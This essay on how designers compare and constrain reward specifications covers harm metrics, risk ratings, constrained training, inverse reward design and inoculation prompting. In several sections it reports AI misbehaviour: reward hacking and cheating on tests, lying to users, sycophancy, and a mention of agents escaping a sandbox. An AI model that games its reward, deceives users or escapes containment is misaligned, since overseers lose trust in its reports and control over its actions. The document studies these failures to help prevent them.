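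A detector that is not part of the reward can still lose its value if designers use it repeatedly to choose which policy to release. Suppose it mistakenly passes 10% of unacceptable policies. If the designers train 20 policies, all of them unacceptable, and the detector's mistakes are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass. A pass is therefore much weaker evidence when the policy was picked from 20 than when it was the only one tested. Designers can avoid this problem by reserving one detector for the policy they finally choose and running it only once.

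## Rules for choosing when the criteria disagree

Once designers have estimated how often each policy fails, how severe its failures are and what share of them somebody catches in time, they can look for dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Designers can drop a dominated candidate without deciding how much any criterion matters.

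Suppose policy B fails 500 times per million uses and policy D fails 600 times, and their failures are equally severe and equally easy to catch. B then dominates D. But if these estimates come from 100,000 trials each, testers saw only 50 failures from B and 60 from D. A gap that small could easily be chance, so the designers should run more trials before dropping D if they have any other reason to like it. They should also count usefulness as a criterion, since a chatbot that refuses every question has very few failures.

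Removing dominated candidates seldom leaves only one. The remaining candidates have different strengths, so the designers need a rule for trading one criterion against another, and reasonable rules can select different candidates.

### Three rules and three winners

In a hypothetical example, designers train a health chatbot on three candidate specifications and get three equally useful policies. Policy A sometimes recommends slightly too much vitamin C. Policy B sometimes recommends a dose that makes the user ill for a day. Policy C very rarely recommends a dose that puts the user in hospital. The designers count one of A's failures as 1 unit of harm and rate B's and C's failures relative to it.

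| Per million uses | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 20,000 | 500 | 1 |
| Severity of each failure | 1 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Share caught in time | 95% | 60% | 10% |
| Expected harm | 20,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| Uncaught harm | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Within both limits | No | Yes | No |

C has the least expected harm, which is the number of failures times their severity. This calculation ignores detection, so it suits cases where catching a failure doesn't reduce the damage.

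If a caught failure does no damage at all, the designers should count only the failures that nobody catches:

uncaught harm = failures × severity × (1 − share caught).

A is now clearly the best choice, because somebody catches 19 of every 20 failures. In practice, a caught failure usually does some harm, if only by wasting a pharmacist's time. A remains the best choice as long as a caught failure does less than about 44% of the harm of an uncaught one. Above that, C is better.

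The designers could also set limits, such as rejecting any policy that fails in more than 0.1% of uses or has any failure with a severity above 1,000. A fails in 2% of uses and C's failures have a severity of 10,000, so only B passes. Yet B has the most expected harm and uncaught harm.

#### When the rate is uncertain

C's rate of one failure per million is hard to verify. Suppose the estimate came from a forecast, and the designers then ran 100,000 trials without seeing a failure. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound is 30 failures per million. At that rate C's expected harm would be 300,000, more than ten times that of either alternative, so C would fall from first place to last.

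The upper bound is deliberately pessimistic, but C would lose its lead at a much lower failure rate. It falls behind A if it fails more than 2 times per million uses, and behind B at more than 2.5. The designers would need 1.5 million trials without a failure to bring the upper bound down to 2 per million. Uncertainty affects A and B much less. In 100,000 trials, A would fail about 2,000 times and B about 50 times, so the upper bounds on their failure rates would be only about 4% and 27% above the estimates.

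However, neither A nor B put anyone in hospital in 100,000 trials either, so by the same reasoning each could do so up to 30 times per million. Including that upper bound for all three policies gives 320,000 for A, 325,000 for B and 300,000 for C, which puts C narrowly ahead again. To count the upper bound against C alone, the designers need some reason to think that A and B don't share its fault. Red-teaming could provide one if testers got dangerous doses from C and an equally thorough search got none from A or B.

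### Multiplying ratings

Engineers combine the same three criteria in failure mode and effects analysis. They list the ways each part of a system can fail, with the causes and effects of each failure. They rate each failure by how severe it is, how often it happens and how hard it is to detect. In the traditional version, they multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number and work on the failures with the highest numbers first. The US military published a procedure for this kind of analysis in 1949, and car makers adopted it in the 1970s.

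Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, work through an example in which a hospital uses a machine-learning model to help find tumours in scans. They rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 for occurrence, severity and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number. The risk that small changes in an image will mislead the model scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. A hardware failure scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, because it is rare and everybody notices it. The hospital would therefore address the model's errors first. It may not have to improve the model itself, because physicians who check every scan can catch its errors, which lowers the detection rating.

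Designers might be tempted to compare candidate specifications in the same way. Here are some invented ratings for the three chatbots, with lower products being better:

| | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 2 | 32 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 125 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 9 | 81 |

A ranks first, then C, then B, the same order as for uncaught harm. But the ratings, like severity levels, only indicate order. The designers could just as well have written 5 for every 2 and 6 for every 5. The ratings would stay in the same order, but the products would be 200 for A, 216 for B and 81 for C. C would replace A as the best candidate even though nothing about the chatbots had changed.

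The standard criticism of the method is that it multiplies positions on a scale instead of actual rates, harms and shares. The product of the actual quantities is the uncaught harm, but the product of the ratings has no clear meaning and can be higher for a less serious failure than for a more serious one. Mercolli and colleagues themselves call the ratings subjective and ask whether it is meaningful to multiply them. In a related argument from 2008, the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that risk matrices, which are grids that combine a rating for likelihood with one for severity, can do worse than random choice when the more severe risks are also the rarer ones, as in the chatbot example.

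Wide rating categories also hide important differences. On the scale used in the hospital example, the lowest occurrence rating covers every failure rate below 0.01%, or 100 per million. C would get a 1 whether it failed once or 30 times per million uses, although that difference moves it from first to last on expected harm. The highest detection rating covers every failure that goes unnoticed more than 20% of the time, so B's 40% and C's 90% would both get a 10.

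In 2019, the American and German car industries' joint handbook replaced the product of three ratings with an "action priority". Engineers use a table to look up how urgently each combination of ratings requires further action. This avoids multiplying the ratings, but somebody still had to choose the table's entries. Engineers also use the table to decide which faults to work on, rather than to choose between specifications. Two candidate specifications that each have a high-priority fault would remain tied.

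A list of failures is useful even without a score. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt the method to AI by listing the causes, warning signs and controls for each kind of failure, without calculating a score. For an AI agent that takes unsafe actions, the causes include excessive permissions and a mistaken target, the warning signs include attempts to use credentials or delete things, and the controls include asking a person for confirmation and being able to undo the action. Designers who make this list for every candidate may find that one control would fix the worst fault of their preferred candidate. They should then compare the candidates with that control in place.

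### Averages, tails and absolute limits

The main argument for comparing averages, such as expected harm, is that they predict the total when a system has many users. Over a billion uses, C would fail about 1,000 times and do about 10 million units of harm, while A would do about 20 million. Luck would change these totals by only a few per cent. If the designers had the rates and severities right, a company that chose A to avoid the hospital cases would accept twice as much total harm.

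The designers may well have these numbers wrong, and the average depends most on the ones they know least about. Pan, Hong and Xie write that heavy-tailed severity is common among AI agents, meaning that most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. A test of 100,000 trials would probably contain none of C's failures, in which case the designers would measure an average harm of zero.

Averages also allow small harms to many people to outweigh a severe harm to one. In the example, 10,001 slightly excessive doses of vitamin C count as worse than a stay in hospital. Some people reject any such trade-off, however many people have the small harm. Others would reply that we accept similar trade-offs whenever we drive to the shops, and that designers who find 10,000 too low should use a larger weight.

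#### Looking only at the worst cases

A tail measure gives more weight to severe failures. The best known is conditional value at risk, which comes from finance. It is the average harm in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of uses. To calculate it, the designers sort all uses by the harm they did, keep the worst 1%, and take the average of those. The result depends on how large a share they keep:

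| Share of uses kept | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 25 | 10 |
| Worst 1 in 100 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Worst 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The worst 1 in 10,000 uses are 100 uses per million. For C, those 100 are one hospital case and 99 uses with no harm, so their average harm is 100. For A, all 100 are slightly excessive doses, so their average harm is 1. A is the best choice if the designers include less than the worst 1% of uses in the average, and C is the best choice if they include more. Including every use would give the ordinary average.

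This measure is useful because it can reveal a rare catastrophe that is not apparent from the failure rate and average severity. Suppose another policy fails 400 times per million uses, with 399 failures of severity 15 and one of severity 10,000. Its average severity is about 40, so it appears better than B on both counts, since B fails more often and with a severity of 50. But the average harm in its worst 1 in 10,000 uses is about 115, compared with 50 for B.

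A tail measure needs good data on the worst cases, which tests are least likely to contain. The average has the same problem, but a tail measure makes it worse by discarding most of the other evidence. It can also ignore a great deal of harm. If A gave slightly wrong doses in half of all conversations instead of 2%, the first three numbers in its column would stay at 1. The designers also have to choose what share of cases to keep, and in the example that choice decides the winner.

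#### Ruling some outcomes out

Designers can set limits without putting a value on every fault, and other fields have long used limits. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compare nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They find that people in all five fields demand guarantees against unacceptable events and use probabilities to assess the remaining risks. They recommend the same combination for advanced AI.

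Nobody can yet give such guarantees for a trained AI system. Engineers can reason about a reactor from its design, but as Touzet and colleagues point out, nobody designs the internal parts of an AI model by hand, so there is no blueprint to reason from. They call for research into provably safe AI systems. Until that research succeeds, "no failure with a severity above 1,000" can only mean that nobody has seen one. B may have passed the limits in the example partly because its worst failures haven't turned up yet.

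A limit also separates policies only into those that pass and those that fail. A policy with 999 trivial failures per million uses passes the frequency limit, while one with 1,001 fails. B passed both limits even though it had the most expected harm of the three.

Designers can avoid much of this by limiting only the failures they consider unacceptable, stating the limit as a probability, and comparing averages among the policies that meet it. For example, they might allow at most one failure per ten million uses with a severity above 1,000, and drop the limit on trivial failures, which the average already counts. This would rule out C, and A would have both lower expected harm and lower uncaught harm than B.

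## Combining, constraining or rejecting the candidates

Besides training on one candidate as written, designers can combine several, limit how often a particular failure may happen, change the instructions a system receives during training, or decide that no candidate is good enough to use.

### Treating a reward as evidence

Someone who writes a reward function usually tries it in a few environments and stops revising when the behaviour looks right. The finished reward is good evidence of what the designer wants in those environments, but weak evidence about anything they didn't contain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses this observation to make a robot cautious in places its designer never considered. Later work by He and Dragan uses the same idea to find new test environments.

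In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward on maps of grass and dirt, but the robot later meets lava, which her reward ignores. The value of a route ξ is w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) counts features such as the cells of each terrain and w gives each feature a weight. Like He and Dragan's program, the robot assumes that the engineer probably chose weights w̃ that work well where she tested them. The probability of each possible set of true weights w* is then

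P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*),

where φ̃ is the average feature count of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training, and β is again the designer's reliability. Z(w*) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. Without it, a set of weights that gave every route a high score would look likely for that reason alone.

No training route crosses lava, so the robot can't infer lava's true weight from her choice. Suppose it considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. The robot earns 20 points for reaching the target and loses 1 per move. A short route takes 4 moves and crosses one lava cell, while a long route takes 8 moves and avoids lava.

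| True weight of lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 16 | 12 |
| +10 | 26 | 12 |
| Average | 16 | 12 |
| Worst case | 6 | 12 |

A robot that maximises the average drives through the lava, so knowing that it is uncertain doesn't help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the long one. (Minimising the largest possible regret would favour the short route here, because the long one could forgo 14 points and the short one only 6.)

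The worst case also depends on which behaviour scores zero. If the robot measured every route against one that crosses a lava cell, the short route would score 16 under all three weights, and the long route would score 22, 12 or 2. The robot would choose the short route, through the lava, because its worst score is higher. In a preliminary comparison, the researchers got the best results by measuring routes against the average behaviour in training, where there was no lava.

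#### The lava experiments

The researchers tested the method on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. They counted the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

One version simulated reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that agreed about every terrain in training, but on the test map one of them misclassified lava as the target. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava if it was closer than the real target. The cautious robot treated the two sensors as equally plausible bases for the reward, so it went to the real target, which both sensors identified.

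In two harder versions, the robots had no feature for lava, only 50 numbers describing each cell. The cautious robot still touched lava much less often than the literal robot when the engineer's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. Both robots did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that labelled every cell as grass, dirt or target. The literal robot could head for lava that the classifier had labelled as a target. The cautious robot found it harder to infer the possible true rewards, because it had to infer them from behaviour planned on terrain the classifier had labelled.

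These results come from small maps and rewards that the researchers chose themselves, so they don't show how well the method handles real designers' mistakes. The robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would like, such as a pot of gold. The true reward also has to be among those the robot considers. For example, if the robot described terrain by its colour, probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue would express what the engineer wants.

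### A separate reward for each environment

Designers who tune one reward for several environments often fix the behaviour in one and break it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let them write a separate reward for each environment. A program treats each reward as evidence about the same true objective and multiplies the evidence:

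P(w* | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w*) · P(w̃₁ | w*, M₁) · … · P(w̃ₙ | w*, Mₙ),

where w̃ᵢ is the reward written for environment Mᵢ. The robot then plans with the average of this distribution.

In one study, 30 people wrote rewards for navigating five grid maps. In another, 60 people wrote rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Across the two studies, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single shared reward, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. The shared reward still led to more regret when it was treated as evidence about the intended reward, so writing the rewards separately itself helped.

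The benefit was smaller in follow-up experiments with a wider range of maps, at 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. It was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain, because with two the choice was easy with either approach, and with all five each map was as hard as the whole problem.

The participants had an easier job than most designers, because the researchers showed them the ideal route and asked them to reproduce it. The formula also assumes that mistakes in different environments are independent. If a designer overlooks the cat in each of five rooms, the program counts this as five separate signs that the cat doesn't matter.

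### When two rewards conflict

Multiplying the evidence works badly when two sources confidently disagree. Every possible true reward is then very unlikely according to at least one source, and the combined result may be meaningless. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) studied this problem in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. Adding or averaging the two rewards, a common response, can produce behaviour that neither reward would produce alone.

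Suppose one candidate rewards a health chatbot for detail, another rewards it for simplicity, and it can give three answers:

| Answer | Detail | Simplicity | Average | Warns of side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 10 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| One plain sentence | 0 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Short list of facts | 7 | 7 | 7 | No |

A chatbot trained on either reward alone would warn the user, but one trained on the average would give the list without the warning. Changing the weights wouldn't help unless one reward got more than 70% of the total weight. Multiplying the two scores, as OpenAI did with helpfulness and safety, would also favour the list.

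The same effect can be useful. In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. One reward picks a one-hour flight for $9, and the other picks a nine-hour flight for $1. Their average picks a five-hour flight for $2, which Alice may well prefer. The two rewards don't show whether she wants a compromise, so the researchers would have the booking assistant ask her.

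They also propose a way to combine behaviours instead of scores, called Multitask Inverse Reward Design. It simulates some runs under one reward and the rest under the other, then infers a reward that would explain the whole mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives a range of possible rewards. If the policies for both original rewards always give a warning, so does the policy for every reward in the range. The researchers proved that none of these policies has a lower true value than the worse of the two originals. But if both originals behave unacceptably, these policies may too.

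Preserving what the two rewards agree on is a mistake if both are wrong. In a simulated kitchen, one reward gives 3 points for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. Neither reward alone would lead the robot to make pasta, so under this method it turns the flour into dough, which is useful for cake and toast. If both scores of 3 were errors, the robot should have made pasta, and now it can't. Under a variant that allows for separate errors in each weight, the robot keeps the flour but cooks nothing until it learns more.

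### Limiting how often an event happens

Designers may find it easier to say how often an event can happen than to choose a penalty for it. Roy's doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), tests this approach on video game characters. The characters had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time.

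Roy and his co-authors first tried the usual method of subtracting a penalty for each violation, testing seven sizes for each penalty. With only the marker requirement, every size was enough to satisfy it. With the marker and lava requirements together, only two of 49 combinations produced a character that met both and was good at reaching the goal. With all three requirements, none of 343 combinations did.

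They then specified the limits directly and let training set the penalties. For each event, a program records C = 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. The average of C is the event's frequency F(π) under policy π. If J(π) is the value of the policy under the main reward and d is the permitted frequency, training looks for

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(F(π) − d).

This expression is called the Lagrangian, and λ is the penalty weight. If there are several limits, each has its own term and weight. Training alternates between improving the policy on the reward R − λC and updating the weight:

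λ ← max(0, λ + η(F − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment.

For example, suppose the limit for lava is 1% of steps, the current weight is 2 and η is 10. If the character spends 5% of its steps in lava, the new weight is 2 + 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 2.4, so the penalty for lava is larger in the next round. If that reduces lava to 0.5% of steps, the weight falls to 2.4 + 10 × (0.005 − 0.01) = 2.35, and the main reward counts for slightly more.

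The character learned to reach the goal under each of five limits separately. With all five together, it obeyed them but failed to reach the goal. Roy and his co-authors fixed this by adding a requirement to reach the goal in 99% of attempts. Learning was fastest when the weight on this requirement could also increase the weight of the main reward, which gave points for progress. The approach also worked with four limits on a larger map with uneven ground, buildings and jump-pads, though training took up to 50 million steps.

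Setting limits was clearly more convenient than guessing penalties, but some of the failed penalties might have worked with more training. Each run in the penalty search lasted 3 million steps, while the runs with five limits lasted 10 million.

#### Impossible limits and unmeasured events

If no policy can meet a limit, the penalty weight keeps growing. When Roy and his co-authors required the character never to touch the ground, the growing weight destabilised training and performance collapsed. They prevented the collapse by making all the weights, including the one on the main reward, add up to 1.

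This keeps training stable, but the policy still can't meet an impossible limit. A weight that keeps rising while the event stays just as common suggests that the limits conflict, or that the policy hasn't yet learned to meet them. The designers may have to loosen a limit, give the system different tools, or reject the candidate.

A limit also works only for events that a program can detect. If a sensor misses half the steps in lava, a measured frequency of 1% means a true frequency of 2%. Training may then push the character towards lava that the sensor misses, just as including a monitor in the reward can lead to failures that the monitor misses. Unlike the cautious robot, a system with a limit on lava has no reason to avoid a hazard that nobody has named.

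Rare events are a problem even with a perfect sensor. Suppose the limit is one event per million steps, the true rate is 30 per million, and each update uses 1,000 steps. About 97% of updates will see no event and slightly reduce the penalty. The penalty still grows on average, but with η = 10 it takes about 3,400 updates to rise by one point. A limit on the average also ignores how the events are distributed. A character could stay within a 1% limit on time in lava by avoiding it in 99 games and spending all of the hundredth in it.

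### Changing the instructions instead of the reward

With a language model, designers can leave a flawed reward or dataset alone and change the instructions that accompany it in training. Two papers from 2025 are named after this method, inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) gives the example of coding solutions that pass particular tests without solving the problem in general. The researchers add an instruction to each training prompt asking for code that works only on the given test, and leave it out when people use the model.

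The idea is that a model told to cheat during training can learn to cheat on request without learning to do it unasked. Jose and Stastny's changes to training instructions limited how much learning to cheat led to misbehaviour on other tasks. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) reports a similar benefit for models trained on insecure code. Instructions that mentioned malice almost completely prevented broad misalignment, while those that mentioned only being evil were somewhat less effective.

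Small differences in wording therefore matter, and designers may not be able to guess which wording will work. The paper on coding solutions suggests testing several instructions on the model before training and choosing the one that brings out the bad behaviour most strongly. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that many instructions failed to bring it out at all, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers had to try ten rewordings of one instruction, and the best asked the model to play a villainous adviser. The method may therefore be hardest to use on behaviour the model won't yet produce when asked.

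Inoculation also leaves the bad behaviour available. A model inoculated against the effects of insecure code could still give misaligned answers when told that it writes *secure* code. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reduced this problem by adding a small set of clean examples without the instruction, which also helped the model keep the desired behaviour. A user could still get the unwanted behaviour by asking for it, though training the model to require a password made this harder. Inoculation is therefore a better remedy for a chatbot that flatters people unasked than for one that can explain how to make a weapon.

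Reinforcement learning adds a complication because the model writes its own training examples, and it will probably cheat more if the prompt tells it to. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) uses different prompts for writing and learning. The model writes its responses under an instruction that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them as if the instruction had permitted it. For example, it might write code after a request for a general solution, but learn from that code under a prompt that allows special treatment of the tests. The paper reports less cheating on incorrect tests, less lying to users and less sycophancy, without any improvement to the reward. However, a model trained on responses that don't match their instructions may become worse at following instructions in general.

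Both methods require designers to know roughly what the reward gets wrong, because they have to describe it in a prompt. The methods are useful when red-teaming has found a fault that nobody knows how to remove from the reward, but they offer less protection against faults that nobody has noticed.

### Rejecting every candidate

Sometimes the best answer is to use none of the candidates. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a sophisticated way of choosing among rewards does not help if every available reward leads to dangerous behaviour. He is responding to an essay in which David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that powerful future AI will learn mainly by reinforcement, and propose rewards that can adapt to users' feedback. Byrnes agrees with the prediction, but denies that anyone knows how to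 make such systems follow commands or care about people.

The argument is valid, but designers need some reason to believe its premise, and a run of failures is limited evidence. If they pick 20 candidates at random from a family and all are unacceptable, up to 14% of the family could still be acceptable, at 95% confidence. Roy's search of 343 penalty combinations failed, yet a different way of setting the penalties met five limits in the same arena.

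Designers have a better reason to give up on a family of candidates when they all fail for the same reason. If every candidate penalises only the lies that somebody detects, no choice of penalty will deter the undetected ones. The designers would need a different source of information, such as evidence from inside the model, before another search was worthwhile.

Even if every reward is flawed, some may be tolerable under restrictions, such as limits on what the system does. If a health chatbot gives wrong doses mostly for children, its designers could restrict it to questions about adults, provided that it can reliably recognise questions about children.

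Optimising less can help too, since Gao and colleagues found that optimising too hard against a flawed reward model can undo earlier gains. Designers can also require a person to approve each prescription before anyone acts on it, so that many failures cause a delay instead of an injury.

These restrictions suit a health chatbot better than the systems Byrnes is concerned about. A pharmacist can recognise a wrong dose, but may not be able to judge a long plan written by a system that knows much more than she does. Restrictions also make a system less useful, so its owners may be tempted to relax them.

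#### What delay costs

Developers sometimes refuse to release a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. That decision involved no comparison of reward specifications, so it does not show whether a different reward would have produced a better model. Refusing to release a model also does not prevent harm during training, such as when OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox in July.

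Before delaying a candidate to improve it, designers should compare it with what people will use in the meantime. Suppose a clinic's current chatbot does 3,000 units of harm a month. The best new candidate would do 1,000, and three more months of work would produce one that does 400. Over those three months, the new candidate would do 3,000 units of harm in total and the current chatbot would do 9,000, so waiting for the better version would add 6,000 units of harm.

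The answer changes if the clinic's patients currently phone a nurse whose mistakes cause 100 units of harm a month. Waiting then results in 300 units of harm instead of 3,000.

The better choice could also change if the new candidate might cause a disaster. Suppose a disaster would do a million units of harm, and three months of testing would find and remove the fault behind it. Keeping the old chatbot is then better if the chance of a disaster in those three months is above 0.6%, because the expected harm would exceed 0.006 × 1,000,000 = 6,000 units. To show that the chance is lower, the designers would need about 500 independent three-month trials without a disaster, which they can't run before release. They would have to rely on a forecast, or on a control that makes the disaster impossible.
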